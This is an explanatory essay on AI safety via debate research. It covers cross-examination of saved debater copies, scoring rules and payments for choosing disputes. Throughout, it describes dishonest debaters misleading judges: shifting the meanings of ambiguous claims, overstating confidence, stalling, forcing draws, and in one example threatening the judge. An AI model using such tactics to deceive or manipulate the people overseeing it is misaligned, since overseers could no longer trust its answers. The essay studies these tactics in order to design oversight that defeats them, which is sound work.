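### Why the judge assumes that one debater is honest

In a structured debate, the judge examines only a small part of each argument and has to rely on the debaters for the rest. Barnes and colleagues therefore told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads.

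This assumption makes the judge's task easier in two ways. First, a debater should lose if there is strong evidence that they lied, however good the rest of their case looks. Second, the judge can treat a claim as true if both debaters accept it. Barnes and colleagues thought looking for evidence of a lie could be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments.

It also means that a transcript may not convince a reader who doesn't make the assumption. The judge learns only that if all the unchallenged statements are correct, the answer is correct. Barnes told Filan that a judge doesn't come away understanding why the answer is correct, as a student might after a good explanation.

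The assumption was true in the experiments because the team had assigned one debater to be honest, but nothing would guarantee it in AI training. If both copies of a model told the same lie, a judge following these instructions would believe it.

Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the best way to play. Suppose judges prefer honesty to every possible dishonest strategy more than half the time. Let *q* be the share of debates in which a debater's opponent lies, and *p* the honest side's chance of winning those debates. Two honest debaters each win half the time, so a debater who is always honest wins a share of

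(1 − *q*)/2 + *qp*.

This is more than one half whenever *q* is above zero, because *p* is more than one half. So an honest debater can win more than half the time against an opponent who ever lies. That opponent would do better to be honest, which guarantees winning at least half the time. Neither side lies, therefore, if both play as well as possible.

This calculation does not use the judge's verdicts on debates between two liars, so honesty would still be the best strategy even if those verdicts were completely wrong.

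### How to read a conceded objection

The team was less comfortable with what it told judges about concessions. When a debate ended before reaching the depth limit, the judge might see several conceded objections and had to decide how much to hold them against the debater who had conceded them. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection if the debaters had argued it out, and that the remaining claims had no obvious flaw that they would probably have recognised.

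Barnes and colleagues write that they are "pretty sure" this is wrong. A debater who is likely to lose risks little by objecting, so a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection that would win more than 10% of the time. The honest debater has a reason to challenge an objection only if challenging it gives a better chance of winning than conceding it.

For example, suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning when the dishonest debater raises an invalid objection. The objection would win one time in five if they argued it out, and challenging it would reduce the honest debater's chance of winning to 80%. If conceding would reduce it only to 85%, it is better to concede. The judge, following the instructions, then assumes that the objection was probably valid, even though the judge would have rejected it four times out of five after further debate. The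 honest debater has also accepted a false statement into their own argument, even though the rules describe them as never misleading anyone.

The researchers couldn't fix this simply by telling judges to give concessions less weight. Conceding would then hurt debaters less, so they would concede more often, and a concession would be even weaker evidence of whether the objection was valid. Giving concessions more weight would make debaters challenge more often, which would again change what a concession meant. How judges should interpret a concession depends on how debaters decide when to concede, which in turn depends on how they expect judges to interpret it. Barnes and colleagues left the problem open.

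### No reward for being less dishonest

Barnes and colleagues also feared that a model might never learn an honest strategy that wins. The argument for assuming that one debater is honest applies to debaters who already play as well as possible, but a model has to learn to do that. Early in training, both copies of the model may make a mixture of true and false claims. If judges reliably prefer complete honesty to dishonesty but choose haphazardly between two dishonest debaters, a model that starts to lie a little less may not win more often, so it may not be rewarded for each step towards honesty.

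One reader commented on their write-up that such a reward might arise anyway. If many debates end when one side catches the other in a lie, the more blatant liar will tend to get caught first, so lying less should help even when both sides are dishonest. But the reader thought this depended heavily on whether judges reward debaters for being right about minor points, because a dishonest debater who is cornered on one will immediately argue that it is irrelevant.

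## Ambiguous claims and cross-examination

The structured rounds made it harder for the dishonest debater to avoid a claim but easier to change its meaning. An argument of about 40 words often leaves no room to define an unfamiliar concept. The next round covers only one claim from that argument, without the surrounding text that might have shown how the debater was using a word. Barnes told Filan that a judge who sees a phrase in one context can easily settle on one reading and never realise that another part of the argument depends on a different one.

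Barnes and colleagues found that seemingly straightforward phrases in the physics debates often had several reasonable readings, and that the outcome could depend on which one the judge accepted. They couldn't tell judges to reject ambiguous arguments, because the honest debater had the same character limit and would inevitably be ambiguous too.

### A claim with two meanings

Suppose the dishonest debater wants to establish a false conclusion, Y. They claim that X is true and that X implies Y, but X is ambiguous. On one reading it is true but doesn't imply Y, and on another it implies Y but is false. The honest debater has to choose one of the two claims to challenge. If they challenge X, the dishonest debater says they meant the true reading. If they challenge the step from X to Y, the dishonest debater says they meant the reading that implies Y. Either defence looks sound to a judge who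 sees only the disputed claim.

Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim but retreats to a modest one under criticism.

The dishonest debater's count of 2 primes "between 5 and 10" is a small example of an ambiguous claim. If the range includes 5, the count is right, but the debater can't add it to the 3 primes up to 5, because both counts include 5. If the range excludes 5, the debater can add the two counts, but the count of 2 is wrong.

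When a phrase has only two possible meanings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent intends. The ambiguity is harder to resolve when any definition that would settle it is too long for the judge to read, especially if the debate contains other concepts that also need explaining. At least two readings then remain after any clarification, and the dishonest debater can wait to see which part of the argument the honest debater attacks before choosing between them.

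### What "the iceberg" means

The problem came up in a debate about the iceberg puzzle. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg would float lower once its air had escaped, displacing more water and making the tub overflow. X is the claim that the displacement increases, and Y is the claim that the water spills over. The debater deceptively used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice together with the air.

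The ice cube from the earlier example shows how much this matters. The cube displaces 92 cubic centimetres of water. If its 20-cubic-centimetre air bubble is entirely below the waterline, the ice displaces 72 of the 92 and the air displaces the other 20. If the air then escapes and water fills the hole, the cube sinks until 92 cubic centimetres of ice are below the surface.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Volume below the surface before the air escapes | Volume below the surface afterwards | Does the displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water level rise? |
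| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ice alone | 72 cm³ | 92 cm³ | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Ice and any air inside it | 92 cm³ | 92 cm³ | No | Yes |

The ice does sink lower and displace more water than before, but it only fills the space the air had occupied, so the water level stays the same.

Barnes and colleagues list further ambiguities in the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". It could refer to displaced air as well as displaced water. If the debaters explain displacement by weight, "weight" could mean the pull of gravity on the iceberg, or that pull minus the small buoyant force of the surrounding air. Any of these ambiguities could determine whether a statement is correct.

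The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge by saying that the opponent's original argument depended on the total displacement increasing, but the opponent is now defending an increase only for the ice. Barnes and colleagues' version of this explanation is about 220 characters long, which would take up most of a 250-character allowance, and the judge would have to compare two rounds to follow it. The researchers report that such explanations didn't seem to work reliably. They expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts, since volume and displacement are fairly easy for a layperson to understand.

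### Questioning a saved copy

The team's solution was to fix the meaning of a statement at the moment a debater makes it. Barnes told Filan that a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant if asked immediately afterwards. With AI debaters, the system can save a copy of the debater at that point, and the opponent can question the copy later in the debate. Unlike the current debater, the copy won't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose whichever meaning helps.

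Saving a copy is easy with a language model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can question the same model again after removing earlier messages of the debate from its context, the text it reads before answering. Removing everything written after the statement being questioned would produce the copy Barnes describes.

To cross-examine under the 2019 rules, a debater chooses an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters. A copy of the debater who wrote that statement replies, also in up to 200 characters. The questioner can ask the same question a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. This happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the exchange the questioner quotes.

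This gives the honest debater a way to deal with the iceberg argument. They ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only to the volume of ice. What they do next depends on the reply:

- **The copy consistently says ice alone.** The honest debater challenges the step to the conclusion. The water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and an increase for the ice alone doesn't establish that.
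- **The copy consistently says ice and air.** The honest debater challenges the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air doesn't sink. It escapes.
- **The copy gives different answers.** The honest debater quotes the contradiction. A copy that chose between the two meanings at random would give ten identical answers only about once in 500 tries.
- **The copy refuses to answer or says that neither meaning is right.** The honest debater rephrases the question to deal with the complaint. If the copy is still evasive, they quote its reply to show the judge that the opponent is being unhelpful.

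A copy may also be mostly but not fully consistent. If it says "ice alone" nine times out of ten, it will give ten identical answers about a third of the time, so the contradiction may not appear. But the honest debater can then treat "ice alone" as the opponent's position and attack the step from that claim to the conclusion.

Evasion can also hurt the dishonest debater later. Suppose the honest debater asks whether some claim C is true, and the copy replies that the question is badly framed. If the dishonest debater later relies on C, the honest debater can show the judge that reply. A debater has to make specific claims at some point to argue for anything, and Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination should force debaters to commit to those claims early. But they called this argument "hand-wavy" and thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still get around the rule.

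The dishonest debater can also use cross-examination, and the freedom to choose among ten answers could hurt an honest opponent. If an honest person words one answer in ten badly, ten attempts will produce at least one bad answer about 65% of the time. One reader of the write-up also asked whether honest debaters might get into trouble by using a term in two senses, such as a value before and after squaring it, but thought the context would probably make the intended sense clear.

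### Barnes's first idea and Voss's suggestion

Barnes told Filan that the idea was mostly not hers. She had wanted debaters to start by writing down every claim they would need, and to refer to one of those claims in each later move, so that they couldn't contradict themselves.

She decided this was unworkable because the tree of possible claims is too large. With three supporting claims per argument, a tree ten levels deep would have 59,049 claims on its lowest level alone. An opponent could also look for a question that the list didn't cover, which would leave even an honest debater without an answer.

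Barnes discussed the problem with Christiano and recalled that he mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss, who had worked on a project involving a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested asking the question to a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. Barnes and colleagues credit a conversation with Voss for inspiring cross-examination.

Cross-examination commits debaters in much the same way without the list. A saved copy of the debater answers only the few questions the opponent asks, but because these could be about any part of the argument, a dishonest debater needs a consistent position on all of it. Barnes and colleagues saw two other advantages. Debaters could use early questions to establish claims that both accepted, and they could make an opponent take a position on a question at any time.

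### The gain from PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect trouble with ambiguity. In the 2018 model, debate can solve problems in PSPACE but nothing beyond it. An algorithm can find the best way to play any debate by trying possible continuations one at a time, which takes only about as much memory as storing the transcript. So debate can't settle questions that require much more memory than that.

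This leads to ambiguity. For example, a computer program might run for 2<sup>40</sup> steps, or about a trillion, and use a million bits of memory. Its state is the contents of that memory at a given moment. Written in zeros and ones, a single state would take a million characters, 4,000 times the 250-character limit.

The dishonest debater falsely claims that the program ends in a certain state, and supports this by describing the state at the start, halfway through and at the end. If the descriptions were exact, the honest debater could halve the disputed stretch with each challenge, as in the prime count, and after 40 challenges only one step would be in dispute.

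But the description of the halfway state has to be short, so it fits many states. In the first round, the honest debater can still handle this ambiguity. Only one halfway state follows from the start and, in Barnes and colleagues' example, only one leads to the claimed end. These two states must differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks for that bit's value and challenges whichever half the answer makes false.

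In later rounds, the descriptions at the beginning and end of the disputed stretch are also vague. Each may have a reading that fits exponentially many middle states, even if no state fits both descriptions, so the honest debater can't find the faulty half with a manageable number of questions.

Cross-examination solves this by letting the honest debater question copies of the dishonest debater saved at the start of the debate. Suppose that, for every bit of every state, such a copy has one answer that it gives more than half the time. Together, these answers form a full record of the computation. The record begins correctly and ends incorrectly, so it must contain a wrong step. The honest debater knows what the copy would answer and can find the wrong step by repeated halving, as if the dishonest debater had written down the whole record.

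A single step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If the dishonest debater gives the values in the record, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes a value to make the step look right, the honest debater asks a copy of their opponent from the start of the debate for that bit. After several attempts, the honest debater can very probably show the judge an answer that contradicts the new value.

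The same approach works when the answer depends on an exponentially long proof. The judge never reads the proof, but copies of the debater can answer questions about any line of it, so cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of up to exponential length that can be checked in exponential time.

The theory of games contains a similar gap. *Constraint Logic*, which presents a framework for comparing the difficulty of games, matches two-player games of limited length with PSPACE. It matches team games of limited length with NEXPTIME, another name for NEXP, when players lack some of the information. Saved copies turn each debater into something like one of these teams, because the copies can't tell each other what they have learned.

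### What the theoretical result assumes

The result applies to debates in which both sides play perfectly. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which lists debate with cross-examination among proposals for supervising AI systems, explains what such a claim means. There must be a way of judging that would let a person with limited ability trust the model's answer to any problem in the class if they knew it was playing optimally, even if they couldn't verify the answer themselves.

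Perfect play may require unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later acknowledged that the PSPACE and NEXP results both assume debaters have such power, and that debaters with realistic limits reach only the class MA in the same analogy.

The honest debater also needs to know how the opponent's copies will answer before choosing what to challenge. Barnes and colleagues assumed that each of two copies of the same model would know everything the other knew. One reader objected that two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would each concentrate on their own, even if they could look at the other's. A debater might likewise work out the details of its own case and neglect the opponent's.

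A reply to this reader suggested giving the debaters the same activations, the intermediate results that a neural network computes as it processes text, so that one model would in effect argue both sides. According to the reply, such details were uncertain, but less uncertain than whether anything of this general kind would work.

Later papers also use "cross-examination" for a different procedure, in which one debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. This is the simplest version of cross-examination in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, which still includes questions to independent copies. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use the word only for this procedure. They show that if a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read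 only log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates. The procedure resembles the full commitment that Barnes had abandoned, except that the debater writes down one computation instead of every claim that might come up.

### How people stood in for saved copies

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two sets of rules meant to give people the same incentives.

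Debaters use the simpler one, good-faith backtracking, when one of them gets an unexpected answer to a cross-examination question. Suppose the honest debater has challenged the step to the conclusion in the iceberg argument, expecting the opponent to say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, but the opponent says it included the air. The debaters go back to the round in which the opponent made the statement, and the opponent confirms this answer. They replay the debate from there, and the honest debater can instead challenge the claim that the iceberg sinks.

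If a debate finishes without any backtracking, both debaters were able to predict every answer they wanted to use. Barnes and colleagues considered this equivalent to making the debaters commit to their answers in advance.

The procedure depends on good faith because a debater who was about to lose could keep sending the debate back, which in principle could make it exponentially long. The debaters also have to discuss their positions with each other openly enough to avoid repeated surprises. So the dishonest debater has to cooperate with part of the procedure while trying to deceive the judge in the rest. The researchers thought this was acceptable if they already had a suitable mechanism for AI systems and only needed to imitate it with people. But debates under these rules can't show what would happen if a dishonest person abused the cross-examination procedure.

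The other version uses two teams of two. Call the debaters A and B.

1. A and B debate while their partners are out of the room. They can write notes explaining what they mean, which both debaters can see but the judge can't.
2. A asks B about an earlier statement. If A suspects that B has adapted the answer to what has happened since, A challenges it.
3. B's partner reads the debate and the notes only up to the earlier statement, then answers the same question.
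4. A's partner reads the whole debate and sees both answers without names. If A's partner correctly guesses which answer came from B's partner, A's team wins the debate.

B's partner stands in for the saved copy. If B has kept to the original meaning, B's answer and the partner's should look alike, and A's partner can only guess which one is B's. If B has shifted to a more convenient meaning, B's answer should look suspiciously well suited to the current dispute, which gives A's partner an advantage. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they published the write-up, and they expected it to have some problems.

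### Objections to the team version

Readers soon found problems, the most serious being that A's partner has a 50% chance of guessing right by luck. One reader pointed out that even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a dishonest team should challenge as soon as it thought its chance of convincing the judge had fallen below 50%. A team with a 10% chance could raise it to 50% without finding any fault in the opponent's answer. Dishonest teams could then win about half their debates on any question, which would make the 90% target unreachable. Another reader called this a "fatal flaw" and said that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success.

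A challenge also leaks information, because A's partner has to read the whole debate to make the guess, while B's partner sees only the earlier part. A team could therefore challenge just to let its partners share information. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, the dishonest team might use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

The reader who objected to lucky guesses proposed limiting A to yes-or-no questions. B and B's partner would both answer, and A would win if their answers differed. The partner could use only B's notes up to the statement in question. This removes the need for a guess, but the reader saw that A could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest partners might well disagree.

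B and B's partner could also agree to say yes to everything. Randomly reversing the question would help, for example by asking one of them whether an animal is a dog and the other whether it isn't. But another drawback raised in the discussion is that yes-or-no questions may catch fewer tricks. A person comparing two full answers can see that "dog" and "canine" mean the same thing in one debate and notice when the difference matters in another.

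One reader raised a separate objection that might also apply to AI debaters. B's partner could predict how the rest of the debate was likely to go and give the answer B would later need. A saved copy of a capable model might do the same if it could guess which part of its argument the opponent would attack. The reader preferred to have A question B directly as soon as an ambiguity appeared. If the answer showed that A had attacked the wrong part of the argument, A could start again on the other part. The reader thought this would be more secure, though it might take longer.

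### A game with no stable way to play

Barnes and colleagues also worried that the ideal version of the game, with saved copies, might lack an equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own.

They illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Partners lose if they choose different moves, and they have no way to coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, the other team can predict this and play paper. If the players choose at random to avoid being predictable, partners will pick different moves two times out of three.

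The dishonest debater has a similar problem. In the iceberg debate, its copies need to agree on what "the iceberg" means, or the honest debater can show a contradiction. But they also need to keep the honest debater from predicting their choice. If the honest debater expects them to say "ice alone" and challenges the step to the conclusion, the copies would do better to say "ice and air". Once the honest debater expects that answer, the copies would do better to switch back to "ice alone".

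In training, the two debaters might keep adapting to each other without settling down, which Barnes and colleagues thought could produce strange or unstable behaviour. They also suspected that cross-examination might give the dishonest debater new ways to delay, create confusion or force a draw.

### How well it worked in practice

The evidence that cross-examination helped is mainly the researchers' own impressions. Barnes and colleagues write that it "seems to help in practice" and was promising in several examples, but they don't give win rates with and without it. In the iceberg example, they predict that the honest debater "should be able to reliably win" after either clear answer.

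The researchers hadn't tried the team version by then, so any early practical experience with cross-examination must have come from another arrangement, perhaps backtracking. If so, both players in those debates had agreed not to abuse the procedure.

The team nevertheless kept cross-examination and grew more confident in it. Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 update lists it as the solution to ambiguity. Barnes told Filan that cross-examination was the rule she was most pleased with, and that ambiguity was one of the problems "we think we just fixed by changing the mechanism."

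## Scoring answers and choosing what to argue about next

A debater who makes clear, consistent claims can still win dishonestly by making true claims that suggest the wrong conclusion, repeatedly returning the debate to the same point, or overstating their confidence. During 2020 the team changed the rules to deal with each of these tactics. Barnes and Christiano list the changes in an appendix to their December update.

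### When every claim is true

A dishonest debater can mislead the judge with true claims alone, as in the ice cube argument that compares the meltwater with the whole cube. The honest debater then has to pick one claim to pursue, even though none of them is wrong. The 2019 rules allowed an objection to the overall structure of an argument. The 2020 rules required every argument to include a separate question about its conclusion: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" Barnes and Christiano call this the meta-debate question.

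The dishonest debater's argument would then have three parts:

- How much space does the cube take up, including its bubble? 120 cubic centimetres.
- How much water does it leave when it melts? 92 cubic centimetres.
- Given these answers, is it better to say that the water level falls or that it stays the same? It falls.

The honest debater accepts the two measurements and disputes the last answer, which becomes the subject of the next round. In that round, the honest debater can ask how much water the floating cube displaced. The answer is 92 cubic centimetres, the same as the volume of the meltwater. The dishonest debater must either deny that figure or explain why ice above the surface affects the water level. Either reply requires a false claim about physics, which the honest debater can challenge.

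This covers the two ways an argument can go wrong in Barnes and Christiano's argument trees. Either one of the supporting answers is clearly worse than the alternative, or the supporting answers don't imply the conclusion. The dishonest debater can still try to move the gap in the argument down a level, because the next round has its own meta-debate question. For example, they might accept that the cube displaced 92 cubic centimetres but deny that this settles the matter. The hope is that each move leaves a smaller gap to defend, until the judge can see that the step doesn't follow.

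### Better answers instead of true claims

Barnes told Filan that the team also had trouble with debates about whether claims were true or false. Her example was "the king of France is bald", when France has no king. Filan thought the sentence was false. Barnes replied that you could formalise it as a claim that a king exists and is bald, but that such cases aren't always so clear.

The physics puzzles have a similar difficulty. "The water level stays the same" is slightly false if the melting ice cools the water and makes it shrink. A debate about whether the answer is true could get stuck on this shrinkage, even though it is far too small to matter to someone asking the question.

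The team therefore had debaters give rival answers to a question, and asked the judge which was better or whether the two were indistinguishable. Each debater supported their main answer with subquestions and answers, and the opponent could propose a different answer to any subquestion, to be judged the same way. According to Barnes, the judge saw only one question, its two answers and the supporting material, rather than the whole transcript.

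This change also lets a debater express uncertainty by saying that one answer is probably right but another is possible. Such an answer can beat a confident one if the debater shows that the confidence is unjustified. A debater might also reject a question's categories. One reader of the write-up by Barnes and colleagues gave the example of whether viruses are alive. People have dealt with that question by understanding the complications and no longer insisting on a yes or no. The reader pointed out that this approach doesn't help someone who has to choose between two actions.

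Which answer is better depends on what the answer is for. Filan used himself as an example. He is an Australian citizen who lives in the United States and has a lot in common with Americans. If someone asks whether he is Australian because they want to know where he lives, "yes" is correct but not very useful.

Barnes thought this would quickly bring in the judge's preferences and ethics. A debater could argue that an answer is better because it will lead the judge to act more ethically. She recalled a team in American policy debate arguing that a verdict in its favour would make policy debate seem more fun and engaging, which would benefit students. That argument had little to do with whether the team's answer was true.

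Filan asked why judges couldn't pick the answer that corresponds more closely to reality. Barnes replied that such an answer might still not tell the person what they wanted to know. Even "Am I sitting still?" has different answers depending on whether you count the Earth's motion through space. She also didn't want to ban appeals to consequences, because people will want to use debate for questions about what they should do.

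Her greater worry was that debaters might persuade a judge to ignore the instructions. She and Hubinger had considered an example they admitted was silly, in which a debater stops discussing the question and tells the judge to pick that debater's answer or suffer horribly. The team had mostly assumed, in both its experiments and its theory, that judges follow the rules. Physics puzzles, such as one about the water around an iceberg, are a weak test of that assumption because the judge has little personal stake in the answer.

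Comparing answers can be difficult even when ethics doesn't come up. In a July 2020 AI Alignment Forum discussion, *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski pointed out that a judge may need to work out whether two answers really differ and whether both could be right. The arguments for them may also use such different concepts that the judge struggles to tell which is stronger. The OpenAI experiments avoided much of this difficulty by using puzzles with one clearly right answer and assigning one debater to defend it.

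### Paying to choose the next dispute

The 2019 rules let the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue. A more even-handed option was to have both debaters propose one and pick between them at random. But Barnes and Christiano saw that a dishonest debater could then ask the same question whenever their proposal was picked, so the debate might never reach a claim small enough for the judge to understand.

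Suppose the honest debater needs to choose five times in a row to reach the error, and the dishonest debater sends the debate back to the start whenever they get to choose. If a coin toss decides who chooses each round, reaching the error takes 62 rounds on average. If the honest debater needs to choose ten times in a row, it takes 2,046. A limit on the number of rounds would end the debate sooner, but it might leave the judge with a question still too big to decide.

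The fix was to make debaters give up a small amount of their score to choose the next dispute. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do so. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them, picked at random, chooses.

In this example with made-up scores, the winner gains 10 points, the loser loses 10, and each choice takes 1 point from the debater who makes it. The debaters are again arguing over whether there are 8 or 9 primes up to 20, and the honest debater needs two choices to reach the false count for the numbers 6 to 10.

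| What happens | Honest debater's score | Dishonest debater's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The honest debater pays for both choices and reaches the false count. | 10 − 2 = 8 | −10 |
| The dishonest debater pays to challenge the honest counts from 11 to 20 and then from 16 to 20. Both are right. | 10 | −10 − 2 = −12 |
| Both offer to pay every time, and the dishonest debater keeps returning to the original question. | 10 − 3 = 7, on average | −10 − 3 = −13, on average |

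In the last case, the honest debater needs two successful coin tosses in a row, which takes six tosses on average, so each debater is penalized for about three choices. The honest debater makes up for these penalties by winning, but the dishonest debater is penalized for the delay and still loses.

Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can pay several times, because the judge's verdict will make up for the payments. A dishonest debater facing an honest argument has no mistake to find, so further payments add to the loss.

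The charge also discourages forcing a draw. Suppose a draw is worth 0 points in the example. Without a charge, a dishonest debater who expects to lose 10 points should delay until the debate ends in a draw. With a charge of 1 point per choice, a dishonest debater who has to make more than ten choices to force a draw loses more points than by losing the debate.

The size of the penalty is a compromise. Finding one false count among a million numbers takes about 20 choices. At one point per choice, the honest debater would lose 20 points and finish on −10 even after winning, which is the score for a loss. At a tenth of a point per choice, the search would take only 2 points off their score, but the dishonest debater could make 100 choices before a draw became worse than a loss. Whatever the penalty, the system depends on the honest debater knowing which choice leads towards the error.

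### What silence tells the judge

If neither debater pays, the judge has to decide how to treat the claims that nobody pursued. Barnes and colleagues had struggled with this under the 2019 rules, when judges didn't know how much to infer from a concession.

abramdemski asked how a judge should treat such claims, and Christiano answered with a rule that depends on how many rounds are left. If there are none, the judge makes their best guess from what the debaters have said. If some rounds remain and nobody has challenged anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended all of their statements in a debate of the remaining length.

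Christiano acknowledged that this assumption would be wrong early in training, when a model might miss obvious errors. Even at the end of training, he thought silence would show only that neither debater expected to gain much by continuing. Deducting points for continuing makes that conclusion more precise. In the scoring example, winning instead of losing is worth 20 points, so a debater who won't give up 1 point for one more choice presumably thinks it would raise their chance of winning by less than 5 percentage points. The judge still has to decide what to conclude when two answers can both survive a debate of a given length. Christiano called this problem "basically the open research question".

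The instructions for human judges were simpler. Christiano said the team just told them to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. If one debater relied on a claim whose opposite would sound equally reasonable, and the other made points simple enough to support conclusively in the time left, he said the second, more helpful debater usually won. He gave no figures for this. He didn't think more precise instructions were what the experiments needed most at that stage.

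abramdemski also objected to telling the debaters how long the debate would last. In the final round, a debater could say something indefensible because the opponent would have no chance to reply. One round earlier, they could say something that takes more than one round to refute, and so on. abramdemski suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every round.

Christiano thought the judge shouldn't accept a claim that isn't self-evident if nobody has time to test it. "I don't know but I suspect X" is then a better answer than "definitely X". The judge's uncertainty about the last claims also carries back to the claims that depend on them, so a debater gains nothing by repeating a circular argument.

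He also said that under the rules of July 2020, a debate about a subclaim, Y, no longer decided the whole debate. The debaters then returned to the original claim, X, where they could make new arguments or one of them could concede. A debater who had made a claim about X that they couldn't defend would eventually receive a penalty for it, in addition to whatever they gained or lost in the debate about Y.

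### Rewarding accurate probabilities

The rules must not penalize honest debaters for saying how sure they are. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge finds out whether the claim is true and picks the debater whose number was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano point out that under this rule, training a model to win as often as possible would teach it to exaggerate.

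Their solution was a proper scoring rule, which gives people the highest score on average when they report the probabilities they actually believe. Under the logarithmic rule, each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what turned out to be true. Scores are measured in nats and are never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Outcome | Honest debater (98%) | Dishonest debater (99.99%) | Honest debater's lead |
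| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim is true (98% of the time) | ln 0.98 = −0.0202 | ln 0.9999 = −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
| The claim is false (2% of the time) | ln 0.02 = −3.912 | ln 0.0001 = −9.210 | +5.298 |

The dishonest debater is still ahead 98% of the time, but only by about 0.02 nats. When the claim is false, the honest debater is ahead by more than 5. The honest debater's average lead is

0.98 ln(0.98/0.9999) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 0.086 nats.

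Across 100 such claims, the honest debater would expect to lose about 2 nats on the true ones and gain about 10.6 on the false ones.

The same thing happens with other numbers. If the right probability is *p* and a debater says *q*, their average score is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*. The average score is highest there, so overstating or understating one's confidence lowers it. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Barnes and Christiano describe it informally as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other. If the claim turns out to be false, the honest debater will have given that outcome 200 times as much probability as the dishonest one, which is strong evidence in the honest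 debater's favour.

This works only if debaters care about the size of their score. Someone who just wants to finish ahead on a single claim should still say 99.99%. Barnes and Christiano therefore specify that debaters are trained to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning, which is easier to arrange for a model than for a person who wants to win. With 100 independent claims, however, the two goals largely coincide, because the honest debater comes out ahead if even one claim is false, and the chance of that is 87%.

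The scoring rule also doesn't make up for a judge who can't tell the probabilities apart. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out some honest arguments for physics puzzles and found that the debaters' largest disagreement about any leaf was roughly 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, a requirement they considered probably unreasonable.

The logarithmic rule gives a similar threshold. If the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96%, a judge who scores both debaters using the judge's own beliefs will favour the honest one only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure that the claim is true. A careful layperson who is 95% sure of a correct claim about buoyancy would side with the dishonest debater.

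### When one answer depends on another

Separate probabilities can also misrepresent what an honest debater knows. Suppose the honest debater remembers that there are 78,498 primes up to a million but has never counted the primes in each half of the range. The dishonest debater says there are 78,499 and supports this with a count for each half. The honest debater knows that exactly one of the counts is wrong but does not know which.

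If the debaters consider each count on its own, the honest debater can only give each a 50% chance of being right. A judge who treats these probabilities as independent will multiply them and conclude there is a 25% chance that both counts are right, but the honest debater knows they can't both be right.

Barnes and Christiano solved this with conditioning, which means giving a probability assuming that something else is true. When a debater asks a series of questions, both debaters answer each one assuming that the questioner's own answers to the earlier questions are correct. The honest debater now says that the first count has a 50% chance of being right and that, if it is, the second has a 0% chance. The chance that both are right is therefore 0.5 × 0 = 0.

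The difference remains in longer arguments. If exactly one of four claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, the honest debater would give each claim 75% on its own. Multiplying these probabilities would give a 32% chance that the whole argument is sound. When each probability is conditioned on the earlier claims being true, the honest debater gives 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%, and the product is zero.

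In practice, the honest debater might put the last number slightly above zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under the logarithmic rule a debater who gives zero probability to something that turns out to be true can never make up the loss.

Conditioning lets the honest debater say exactly how much they know, but it doesn't help them identify which claim to challenge. The dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, and none of the 2020 rules prevents that.

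### Which rules people tried

The evidence that people used these rules varies. Barnes told Filan that the team moved to comparing answers after having trouble with true and false claims. Barnes and Christiano's sample arguments about physics puzzles also use this format. They give an honest and a dishonest answer to each subquestion, and the debaters' probabilities for some leaves, so people at least prepared arguments in this form.

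There is less evidence that people played for points. Barnes and Christiano include payments, proper scoring and conditioning in a set of rules for debates between machine-learning models, and they explain the scoring rule in terms of training those models. Their separate list of adjustments for human debates covers the choice of judges, the wording of puzzles and substitutes for saved copies, but not scores or payments. The human debates may have used the scoring and payment rules unchanged, or may not have used them at all.

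The August 2020 recruitment notice doesn't settle the matter. In it, Barnes calls the rules "somewhat complicated" and says judges would decide the final round, but she doesn't mention a running score. She later told Filan that failing to focus on the right dispute was one of the problems the team thought it had fixed, but she gave no results for debates with and without the charge.

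## Arguments whose errors neither debater can find

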